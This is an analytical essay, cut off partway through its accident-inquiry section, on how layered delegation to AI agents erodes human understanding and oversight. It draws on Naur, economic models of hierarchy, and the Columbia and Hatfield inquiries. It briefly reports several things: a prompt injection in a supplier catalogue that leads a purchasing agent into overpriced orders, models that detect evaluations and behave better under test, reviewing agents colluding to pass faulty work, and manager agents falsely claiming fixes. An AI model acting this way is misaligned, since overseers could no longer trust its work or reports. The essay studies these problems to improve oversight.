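# How human understanding is lost through layers of delegation: what management experience suggests about overseeing AI-built systems

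## What is delegated, and what it means to understand a system

Delegation is giving another person or system a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. Organisations get most large things done this way, but the person who delegates ends up knowing less about the work than the person who does it. In the 2020s people began to delegate technical work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Some of those agents now pass parts of the task to other agents and check what comes back. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Organisations have long experience of supervising supervisors, and that experience is relevant to how well people will understand the research and products that AI systems make for them.

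### A payment program in three stages

In the first stage, an engineer at an online shop writes the program that charges customers' cards. The connection to the bank sometimes fails, and a program that simply tries again may charge a customer twice. So she gives every order an identifier and sends it with each attempt, and the bank charges only once per identifier.

In the second stage, an AI agent writes the program, and she reads its code before release. In the third, she works through an orchestrating agent, which divides the task among other AI agents, some writing the code and others reviewing it, and collects their results. She reads one page and learns that the tests pass, the reviewing agents raised two concerns, the writing agents dealt with both, and the orchestrating agent recommends release.

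A layer is one step in the chain of supervision between the person at the top and the work. The first stage has no layers and the second has one. The third has three, because the engineer supervises the orchestrating agent, which supervises the reviewing agents, which check the writing agents. In the second stage her supervision is direct, meaning that she judges the work by examining it, in this case by reading the agent's code. In the third stage it is indirect, because she relies on another supervisor's reports, checks or ratings. She could still read the code, but the arrangement is meant to spare her from doing so.

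Layers appear because of limits on the span of control, the number of people or agents that one supervisor directly oversees. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, take the term from management research and ask how many AI agents one expert can watch before getting tired or missing too many errors. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, guesses that the limit is fewer than ten, and would therefore outlaw large swarms of agents. His figure isn't based on measurement, but if it is roughly right, a job that occupies a hundred agents must either have layers or go largely unsupervised. An orchestrating agent reduces the engineer's span to one, but puts her three steps away from the code.

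### Passing tests, knowing what a system does, understanding it

The engineer may be confident only that the tests pass. Verification means establishing that a result meets a stated test, and a person can verify a program without being able to read a line of it. She may also know what the system does, for example that it repeats a failed charge up to three times and that the customer still pays only once. She can learn this from a good summary. Working understanding is the further ability to explain why a system is designed the way it is, predict what it will do, and change it correctly.

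The difference shows when the program has to change. Suppose the shop decides to let customers split an order between two cards. Someone with working understanding sees at once that both charges will carry the same order identifier, so the bank will discard the second as a repeat. No existing test covers this case, and even an accurate description of the program may contain no warning about it. An agent might solve the problem by adding a new random number to the identifier each time it sends a charge for a split order. The new feature then works and its tests pass. But if a bad connection makes the program resend one of those charges, the bank can no longer recognise it as a repeat, and the customer can again be charged twice.

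*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a real case of the same kind. Student teams on Storey's entrepreneurship course were building software quickly, but in week eight one team stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey went through it with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt, and in an earlier blog post (2026) she warned that it tends not to show up as failing builds.

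Other programmers report much the same. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners, and finds repeated accounts of people losing their understanding of a system without noticing, while the code still worked and passed its tests. The review shows that the worry is common among people who write about their work, but it cannot establish how common the problem is, because it reports no frequencies, Storey co-wrote it, and many of the accounts respond to her post.

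Storey qualifies this standard by noting that no single developer ever understood the whole of a large system. Teams managed because their members understood enough between them, and someone usually knew the part in question. The engineer in the third stage therefore does not need to understand everything herself, but she may have no colleague to ask about the parts she does not understand.

### Naur's argument

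The idea that a program's builders know something its text doesn't contain comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, which they carry in their heads, and that the documents are secondary. He was opposing the common view that programming means producing program text and documents.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something well and also to explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. In Naur's account, a programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the program corresponds to which part of the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and respond constructively to requests for changes. Working understanding is nearly the same as having a theory in this sense. Naur doesn't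 list prediction, but it is hard to see how anyone could make good changes without it.

His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one. Group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and its contract gave it the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten years,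 the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur's second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and full guidance, but still regularly ran into difficulties that the first group easily resolved.

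Naur argues that documents fall short because a good change depends on seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. In his view, nobody can write down the criteria for such similarities, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. Understanding Newton's mechanics requires knowing that force equals mass times acceleration, and also seeing that a pendulum and a planet are both instances of that law. In the payment program, a programmer has to see that two cards on one order look to the bank like one card tried twice.

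In Naur's terms, a program lives as long as a team that has its theory stays in control of it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur wrote that re-establishing the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible", and he advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

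One reply is that Naur mistook programmers' habit of neglecting documentation for something unavoidable. The compiler case counts against this, because group B had full documentation, and it covered the very facilities that group B overlooked. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) counters Naur with the view that well-composed natural language is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory. In literate programming, a program is written as an explanation for human readers, with the code set inside it. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, considers code itself the first medium of knowledge that can check its own contents, because a machine can run it. This view has some merit where agents do the programming, since an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can work only from what somebody has written down. But running code is a way to verify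 whether a claim holds. Monperrus compares code with speech, writing and the internal parameters of language models on thirteen properties, and none of them concerns whether the reason for a design choice survives.

A harder objection to answer is that an AI model can patiently explain a program, including by answering questions that a document's author did not foresee. Naur's position leaves room for this. He thought a newcomer could acquire a program's theory by working closely with people who had it and doing the relevant things under guidance, much as one learns an instrument. An AI model that had the theory might be able to teach it, but the model may not have it. If it keeps no record of why an agent made a choice, the reason it offers is a reconstruction, and Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner's complaint that such reasons can be confident inventions. The engineer in the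 third stage also reads about changes that agents have made, instead of making changes and having them corrected as Naur's newcomer does. Storey warns that teams that let AI write their explanations appear to understand their systems and have more trouble noticing when they don't.

Naur's two cases cannot establish that reviving a program's theory is impossible, and he himself half conceded that a revival might succeed, though it would be costly and produce a somewhat different theory. His claim that the theory is inextricably bound to human beings now looks doubtful. Computers routinely recognise faces after learning from examples, although nobody can write down the criteria for doing so. AI agents may well hold something like the theory of the programs they write, at least while working on them. Naur's claim about people is better supported. Excellent documents gave group B much less understanding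 than building the compiler had given group A, and the engineer in the third stage has neither built the program nor read it.

### The argument in four premises

Naur's subject was one team handing a program to another. Add what managers have long said about hierarchies, and there is a more general argument about people who direct AI agents through layers:

1. Each layer of supervision loses or slants some of the information that passes through it.
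2. Supervisors who stop doing the work lose the ability to judge it.
3. Decisions then pass, in effect, to those who are informed, whoever formally makes them.
4. Teams of AI agents resemble organisations in these respects.

If all four are true, people will keep formal control of systems that they do not understand and are badly placed to question.

The first premise applies in both directions. On the way down, a goal becomes a plan and the plan becomes action. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, argues that each of these steps creates its own conditions for failure. On the way up, a reviewing agent may remark that it could not test the program against the real bank, but one report may reduce this to a "minor concern" and the next may omit it. A fuller report can restore lost detail, but it does little to correct slant if its writer benefits from sounding positive.

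There is plenty of testimony for the second premise. In *Stack Underflow* (2026), Malouf, a software engineer with more than ten years of coding experience, describes taking a coding test after a period of leaving the work to agents. He could not write the solution, though he could have taught it. This is good evidence that the ability to do the work fades, but the premise concerns the ability to judge it, and Malouf thought he still had his grasp of architecture. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) explains what would follow for regulation if judgement also faded: a rule can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can tell when to.

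The third premise is about what economists call real authority, meaning effective control over a decision. Only the engineer can approve the release, but if all she knows is what is on the page in front of her, whatever determined its contents has largely determined her answer. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect a loop in which developers who no longer understand their systems come to depend on AI for decisions they cannot evaluate, though they add that nobody has yet investigated it.

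The argument depends less on the fourth premise, that teams of agents resemble organisations, than it seems to. The second premise, that a supervisor's skill fades with disuse, would hold even without that resemblance, because the supervisor is human in either case. The resemblance matters most for the first premise, because people in a hierarchy slant their reports for reasons, such as career concerns and fear of blame, that agents may not share.

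Many people have already compared delegating to AI with managing people, and some have built systems on that model. *OrgAgent* (2026) arranges agents in layers of governance, execution and compliance, like a company. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) has manager agents plan and review the work of others from text alone, partly because managers with access to the files tended to declare that a fix was already in place instead of analysing the problem. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, are optimistic, and find that the lessons Anthropic drew from building a team of research agents read like a classic manual on delegation. A forum post, *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition*, is pessimistic. It starts from the claim that only the top and bottom of a hierarchy are in touch with reality, while everyone in between tries to look good to a direct superior, and conjectures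 that chains of automation will develop the same problem.

Spinellis (2026) gives the fullest treatment in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*. He thinks much of the resistance to AI delegation is moral panic, but his examples show how badly delegation can go wrong. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after its managers failed to understand what a trader, Nick Leeson, was doing, and Boeing contracted out so much of its 787 airliner that it weakened its own ability to see and fix problems. Spinellis would delegate to agents only where the organisation retains enough expertise to judge the result. He also doubts that an agent would hesitate over an absurd instruction or report an ethical concern, as a conscientious employee might. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls teams of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like departments, they divide work and lose context when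 they hand it over, but prompts, memory and permissions hold them together, rather than trust, employment and moral accountability.

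## Economic models of supervision through layers

The economist Oliver Williamson gave a simple mathematical form to the claim that each layer of supervision loses something. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) attributes the limit on firms' growth to control loss, the gap between what the top of a hierarchy wants and what the bottom does, which builds up over layers.

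### Losses that multiply

Let α be the share of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's aims. If α is 0.9 at every layer, someone two layers down serves nine tenths of a set of instructions that were only nine tenths right, so 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of that person's work serves the person at the top. After k layers the share is α^k, which is 59% for five layers.

Williamson based his explanation of control loss on psychology experiments by Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture along a chain, each working from the previous version. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reproduces Williamson's favourite example, in which eighteen people in turn copied a drawing of an owl and ended up with a recognisable cat. None of them was trying to change the drawing, so Williamson expected control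 loss even where everyone in a firm shares the same aims, and more of it where they don't. He added that attention is limited, so an executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new part of the firm only by learning less about the old parts.

Suppose every manager oversees ten people, everyone earns the same wage, and a worker whose effort perfectly serves the owner's aims produces goods worth twice that wage. With α at 0.9 and five layers, the firm has 100,000 workers, who do as much useful work as 59,000 perfectly directed ones. Their output is worth about 118,000 wages. The payroll, including managers, is about 111,000, so the firm makes a profit. A sixth layer multiplies the payroll by ten but the useful output only by nine, so the firm makes a loss. It could avoid the extra layer by having each manager oversee more people, but each subordinate would then get less attention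 and α would fall.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same reasoning to chains of AI agents. In their model, if each handover loses a share ε of the user's intent, k handovers lose 1−(1−ε)^k. This is Williamson's formula with α equal to 1−ε. With ε at 0.03, a chain of five agents loses 14.1% of the intent and a chain of ten loses 26.3%. The 3% is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

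In their account, an AI agent has no interests of its own, but intent still gets lost because users can't write down everything they want, agents act on material that users never see, and users see results without the reasoning behind them. They imagine a purchasing agent that reads an instruction planted in a supplier's catalogue to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They propose that no agent should pass on more authority than it received. This limits the damage a misunderstanding can do but doesn't prevent the misunderstanding.

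Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that control can also collapse over time without any new layers. They simulated a boss and a perfectly honest worker who exchange orders and reports, with a little noise in each message. A boss with a distorted picture asks for the wrong information, which makes the next report less useful and the picture worse. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions, and in the other two it collapsed later. However, an earlier version of the simulation produced no collapse. Control collapsed only after they assumed that answers deteriorate faster than questions. The simulation shows how such a spiral could happen, but it doesn't support the claim of inevitability in their title.

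### Unpredictable checks

Williamson assumed a value for α without explaining what determines it. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain it by assuming that people shirk. They concluded that whether layers limit a firm's size depends on whether employees can tell when someone is monitoring them.

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) goes through the argument that the height of the hierarchy does not limit a firm's size, as long as hiring people is profitable at all. Supervisors check on their subordinates and dock the pay of anyone they find idling. If the checks are unpredictable, one supervisor can keep several people working, since any of them might be checked next. The owner can keep the supervisors working in the same way, and they can do the same to another level of supervisors below them. Because the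 firm can repeat the same wages and span of control at every level, workers at the bottom of ten layers have as much reason to work as those directly under the owner.

If employees know exactly when a supervisor is watching, they work only then. Getting 100 people to work half of each week takes 50 person-weeks of supervision every week. Supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so the level above them must supply another 50 person-weeks. The same is true at each level up to the owner, who has only one person-week to give, so adding layers gains nothing in this case.

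The condition matters for AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced language models detected that they were being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its supervisor is like an employer whose staff know when they are being watched. Spot checks will then reveal little about the model's usual behavior unless they look like ordinary tasks.

Economists disagree about how much of Williamson's argument holds. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss Calvo and Wellisz's result as dependent on heroic assumptions and say that others have refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee reports that it holds under several more realistic assumptions. But Calvo and Wellisz studied a different kind of loss from Williamson's. They assumed that supervisors report honestly and affect output only by making other people work, so no one in their model can garble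 a message. Unpredictable checks can stop people from idling, but they can't correct an instruction that somebody misunderstood three layers up. Williamson's kind of loss is more worrying with AI agents, because an agent that never idles can still misread what its user wanted.

### Who decides when the superior doesn't know

A superior who loses information also loses power over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first, and some would do serious harm. The superior has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e.

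If the superior is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because a guess of her own might turn out much worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1−E)e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is.

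Suppose e is 0.9. When E is 0.6, the subordinate has real authority with probability 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If the superior takes on more work and E falls to 0.1, that probability rises to 0.81. She can still overrule any decision, but he now settles about four in five.

How much she loses depends on how well his favourite project suits her. If it is worth on average 80% as much to her as her own favourite, the fall in E reduces her expected value from 89% of the best possible to 75%. If it is worth only 30% as much, her expected value falls from 71% to 34%. She signs the approval either way, so nobody can tell from the record of approvals whether her loss of real authority was harmless or serious.

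Aghion and Tirole find that the loss can have a benefit. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a superior who knows less gets more initiative from her subordinates. A wide span of control is one way she can commit to interfering less, and they find that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded. The figures above leave out this benefit because they hold e at 0.9. It may be smaller with AI agents, since it isn't obvious that the prospect of being overruled would make an agent investigate less thoroughly.

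The superior's readiness to approve depends on the assumption that an informed subordinate never recommends anything worse for her than doing nothing. Where that is doubtful, Aghion and Tirole point out that she can use her formal authority to withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence, which she can check, that rules out the harmful project. In the payment program, the engineer could refuse to release the code until she had seen a test in which the bank connection fails in the middle of a split order. She would need to understand the system well enough to think of asking for this test, and she would need to ask early because, as Aghion and Tirole remark, company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

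### When the supervisor sides with the supervised

The supervisors in the models so far have all been honest. Mookherjee explains a model by Tirole (1986) in which a supervisor may do better by helping the person he supervises mislead the owner. For example, a builder digging foundations might know that the ground is soft. The owner doesn't, so she has to pay enough to cover the possibility of rock. She hires an inspector, who sometimes finds proof of what the ground is like. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it and say that he found none.

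Suppose proof of soft ground would cost the builder £10,000. An inspector on a fixed salary gains nothing by producing it, and the builder would pay up to £10,000 to keep it hidden. The owner can offer the inspector a reward at least as large as the bribe, but the inspector's income then depends on whether he happens to find proof, and a cautious inspector will want extra pay for bearing that risk. The owner can also give the builder weaker incentives, so that he gains less by hiding proof, but he will then work less hard.

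An inspector who would never expose the builder can still be worth hiring if he costs little. When the ground really is rock, the builder wants the owner to know, and the inspector will supply the proof. All the evidence the owner receives is therefore genuine, but it only includes facts that excuse the builder. She could check every document the inspector sent and still not discover what he left out.

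A writing agent and a reviewing agent can collude without a bribe. If both score better when a task counts as finished, both gain from overlooking a fault. Adding another reviewer with the same interest won't help. Mookherjee describes an extension of Tirole's model in which an outside auditor cross-checks the inside one. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise want at least one agent in any chain to verify the work against an independent source.

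Private knowledge can be costly even without collusion. In *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) show how subordinates can profit from knowing more than the owner about what the firm can do. The owner can recover some of that profit only by distorting the subordinates' incentives, and the resulting inefficiency depends partly on the hierarchy's length.

### Passing up only the exceptions

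It also makes economic sense for managers to know little about routine work. Knowledge is expensive to acquire, so it is wasteful to give it to people who will rarely use it. Suppose ten workers each meet 100 problems a month, of which 95 are routine and five need special training. If the firm trained all ten, each would use the training only five times a month. It would be cheaper to train one specialist and send her all 50 difficult problems. If some problems are too rare or too hard even for her, the same reasoning justifies another specialist above her.

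This arrangement is management by exception. In economic models of hierarchies built around knowledge, it is efficient because the manager doesn't have to spend time learning about ordinary cases. On this view, the engineer who reads one page about her payment program is doing what she should in a well-designed organisation.

This arrangement is weak because it relies on the workers to recognise exceptions. If they recognise only 60% of the difficult problems, the specialist receives 30 a month. Even if she solves them all, her perfect record won't include the other 20, which the workers mishandle as routine. The AI agent that adds a random number to each charge for a split order is in the workers' position. It treats the problem as an ordinary one that it has solved, so it has no reason to consult anyone.

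Tomašev and colleagues explain this difficulty with a term from management theory, the zone of indifference, which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. An AI agent with a wide zone complies with anything that breaks no explicit rule, and in a long chain each agent may pass a slight misunderstanding to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to take to a person. That would help, but it relies on the agent's judgement in the cases where that judgement is in question.

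A supervisor can instead review some actions that nobody has flagged. Darapaneni and colleagues give a formula for how many, weighing the cost of a review against the harm from an unreviewed action. If the expected harm is 80% of the cost of a review and errors don't spread, reviewing anything wastes money. But unreviewed errors can lead to more errors, and at the rate of spread the paper uses as an illustration, the best policy is to review about 92% of actions. A supervisor who considers only the likely harm from each action itself will therefore review far too few.

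### Layers as checks and as relays

An extra layer can make a hierarchy safer, leave its head worse informed, or do both. Suppose three reviewing agents examine the payment program in turn and each catches 80% of faults. If their misses are independent, a fault escapes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they have identical blind spots, the second and third add nothing and 20% of faults escape.

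Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes, and AI models do share some of their errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults, and half of those are faults that no reviewer can see. Then at least 10% of all faults will go undetected, however many reviewers there are. Two reviewers bring the share of missed faults close to that minimum, and adding more reduces it very little.

Now suppose one reviewer has a doubt that only the engineer can settle, such as whether to delay the release until someone can test the program with the real bank. The warning has to pass through three layers, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, so it reaches her 51% of the time. Each layer here acts as a relay, and every added relay makes the warning less likely to arrive, even if no one softens bad news on purpose.

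| Number of layers | Faults missed, separate blind spots | Faults missed, half of each reviewer's misses shared by all | Warnings that reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 33% |

A hierarchy can therefore become better at finding faults while its head learns about fewer of them. This does little harm when the reviewers can repair what they find, but it is dangerous when the fault lies in the goal or the design, because the person who has to decide what to do about it may never hear of it.

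One solution is to let reviewers report to the top by more than one route. If the engineer had a second chain of three relays, independent of the first, a warning would reach her by at least one route 76% of the time instead of 51%. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates such arrangements using Williamson's model for hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, adding a second hierarchy alongside the first, mentoring, or stronger links between neighbouring levels. A direct line from each reviewer to the engineer would carry warnings even more reliably, but it would widen her span of control, which the layers were meant to keep narrow.

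### Independence, repair and fixed aims

The multiplication in α^k assumes that losses at different layers are independent. Suppose instead that half of all tasks are easy and lose nothing, while the other half are confusing and lose 20% at every layer. The average loss per layer is still 10%. After five layers, an average of 66% of the work serves the top, more than Williamson's 59%, but the easy tasks come out perfectly while the confusing ones keep only 33%. Someone who samples a few results could easily see only the good ones.

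Some evidence suggests that AI agents' errors cluster in time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) used records of coding agents' work to compare two ways of predicting errors, one of which took account of the agent's earlier errors in the session. The method that used past errors predicted better in 78 sessions held out for testing, which contained 52 errors. It also better predicted failures in a separate set of 950 test runs. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and some of their labels provisional. The analysis also doesn't establish that one error causes the next, since a hard task could produce both. This may not matter much to a supervisor, because a recent error is a reason to look more closely either way.

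Williamson also assumed that nobody repairs a loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this by arguing that a garbled order is unlikely to correct itself further down. That is true of a chain of whispers, where each person hears only the previous version. But an agent that can reread the user's original request may notice that its instructions differ from it. Suppose that each layer loses 10% of what is still right and restores 30% of what has gone wrong. After five layers 77% is right, compared with 59% without repair, and the share never falls below 75%, however many layers are added. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which false statements faded as they passed along chains of agents, although factual information was also lost. Whether agents can see the original request may therefore matter more than how many agents there are.

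The assumption of fixed aims is harder to correct with a better formula. Williamson measured the work at the bottom against what the top wanted at the start. But people often discover what they want by seeing what is possible, and a subordinate who departs from an order may know something that would have changed it. If the bank changes its rules and an agent adapts the payment program without being told to, this is control loss under the model, though the engineer would probably be grateful. She might also be alarmed that nobody had asked her. Control loss and loss of understanding can each occur without the other.

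None of these models can show how large the losses are in a real organisation, let alone in a team of AI agents. The percentages depend on the values assumed, and Calvo and Wellisz's reply shows that even the direction of an effect can depend on a detail of how supervision works. Mookherjee concludes that economists still have no workable model that derives the size and structure of firms from supervision and collusion.

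The models also barely cover working understanding. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior is informed if she knows what each project is worth. The engineer could know that, and hold real authority over the release, without being able to explain the program or change it safely. Skill also never fades in the models, so a specialist who has dealt only with exceptions for ten years judges them as well as she did on her first day. The models therefore cannot test the premise that supervisors who stop doing the work lose the ability to judge it.

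## Accident inquiries: NASA, Railtrack and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the economic models, a superior is either informed or not, and the models include no account of how she stops being informed. Accident inquiries can trace this in detail because investigators read the organisation's emails, contracts and meeting transcripts. Three accidents raise the question of in-house capability, which is an organisation's continued ability to do, or judge for itself, the work it gives to others. NASA, the British rail company Railtrack and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each handed technical work to outside companies while remaining responsible for the result.

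### NASA moves from oversight to insight

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. On re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

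Contractors had always done much of the work on the shuttle, but NASA's engineers used to check it closely. At the Kennedy Space Center, which prepared shuttles for launch, a contractor's team and a government team checked each other's work. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, told NASA that the shuttle was mature and needed considerably less oversight. NASA was then managing 86 contracts with 56 firms. In 1996 it signed a single contract for much of the shuttle's operation with United Space Alliance, a company that Lockheed Martin and Rockwell had set up for the purpose.

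Under the new contract, the company would handle "oversight" of production and safety, and NASA would keep "insight" through reviews and performance measures. NASA replaced much of its direct supervision with indirect supervision and cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. It still owned the shuttles, ran audits and decided whether to launch.

NASA's own staff on the shuttle program fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002, a cut of 55%, while the contractors' staff fell by 40%. The number of people working on the shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003. The Board found that experienced engineers moved to other jobs and less experienced ones took over as the managers monitoring the contract. NASA came to depend more on its contractors' judgement while it was losing the people who could assess it.

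José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton in August 1995 that the plan to remove the cross-checks was the biggest threat to crews since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. He admitted that keeping two teams was expensive. For several years the change seemed to do no harm, and in November 1996 NASA's safety advisory panel reported that the streamlining had created no unacceptable risks. After some close calls in 1999, however, another review team warned that the program was losing its safeguards and that some important technical areas had only one expert each.

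### How managers heard about the foam

Cameras had recorded the foam strike, and NASA's photo analysts found it the day after launch. A team of engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The tests behind the model had used pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The team estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, which was 640 times as large, though later analysis lowered the ratio to 400. Boeing had recently moved the work from California to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston group used Crater without guidance from the experienced engineers, and nobody asked them for help.

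The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests, and none produced a picture. A manager told one of the team's leaders that the program would ask for images only if the need was "mandatory", but the team could hardly prove that without images.

On the morning of 24 January the team's findings went up through the hierarchy. At seven o'clock the engineers presented for 40 minutes to Don McCormack, who managed the room where engineers assessed problems during the flight. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway outside. The team concluded that its analysis showed no danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. The title of one slide suggested that the test data were conservative, and only the slide's last lines showed that the foam was far outside the range of the tests.

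At eight o'clock McCormack summarised the presentation for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. He first gave the conclusion that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, then mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether that meant no catastrophic damage, only some tiles to replace, and he agreed. She checked the point twice more. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

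The Board described this as information getting "rolled-up" as it rises. Doubts could be lost without anyone lying, because each version was shorter than the last and the reasons for doubting the conclusion took up more room than the conclusion itself. The engineer supervising the payment program would face the same problem if her one-page report listed the tests as passed but left out that they covered only small orders.

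However, better summaries might not have saved Columbia. Two days before the meeting, senior managers had asked the right question in emails: whether the foam had hit hard enough to let heat burn through. One of them named the panels on the front edge of the wing as vulnerable. Late on 23 January, the night before the engineers presented their findings on the damage, a flight director wrote to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Calvin Schomburg, a NASA tile expert, also assured managers that the damage was minor. The team's analysis concentrated on tiles, but the foam had broken a carbon panel.

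The engineers were also wrong. On 27 January a group of them agreed that the flight was safe, although most still wanted photographs. Even if Ham had received their full analysis, she would have had the wrong answer along with good reasons not to trust it. She, or someone advising her, would have needed to know enough to see that those reasons mattered more than the answer.

### Railtrack's rails

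When the British government privatised the railways in the 1990s, Railtrack took over the track and contracted out its maintenance. On 17 October 2000 an express from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at 115 miles an hour. According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), four people died and 70 were injured, and the immediate cause was a rail that fractured and then broke into fragments.

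Railtrack knew about the defect in that rail. Bradley writes in *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* that the cracks had been spotted 11 months earlier and that the rail was due for replacement. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan outlet, described a draft report by the body Railway Safety that was leaked to the *Financial Times*. According to this account, Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known of the defect for two years, quarterly ultrasonic tests had shown serious fatigue that called for immediate action, and replacing the track within six months had been proposed. The draft was not a final finding, but both accounts agree that the contractor's inspections had found the defect. The failure came somewhere between the decision to replace the rail and the work of replacing it.

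At Hatfield, Railtrack failed to act on what it knew. After the accident, the same kind of cracking could exist anywhere on the network. Because Railtrack could not say with confidence which other rails were close to breaking, it imposed emergency speed restrictions across the country, and the disruption lasted for months.

Suppose that 1,000 stretches of track have some cracking and 20 of them are dangerous. A company that knows which 20 can slow trains there and repair those stretches first. If it knows only that about 20 are dangerous, it has to slow trains on all 1,000 or risk another derailment. In ordinary times the trains run equally well either way, so the difference appears only when something goes wrong and someone has to decide quickly where else it might happen.

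The same would be true of software. If the payment program charged a few customers twice, an engineer who didn't understand it might have to stop taking payments altogether instead of switching off only the faulty feature.

Experts disagree about who or what was to blame for the Hatfield crash. Kemp notes in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that the official inquiry blamed the maintenance contractor's failures and Railtrack's poor supervision. He argues that much of the blame belongs to the way privatisation divided responsibility for the railway. He thinks the inquiry looked mainly at how people operated the system and too little at how others had designed it.

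### The FAA and the MCAS software

A government authority must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. In the United States that authority is the FAA, which certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

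Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS acted on readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air without comparing several sensors, so a single faulty reading could set it off. The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from ten aviation authorities and NASA, to find out how the agency had come to certify this design. The team published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

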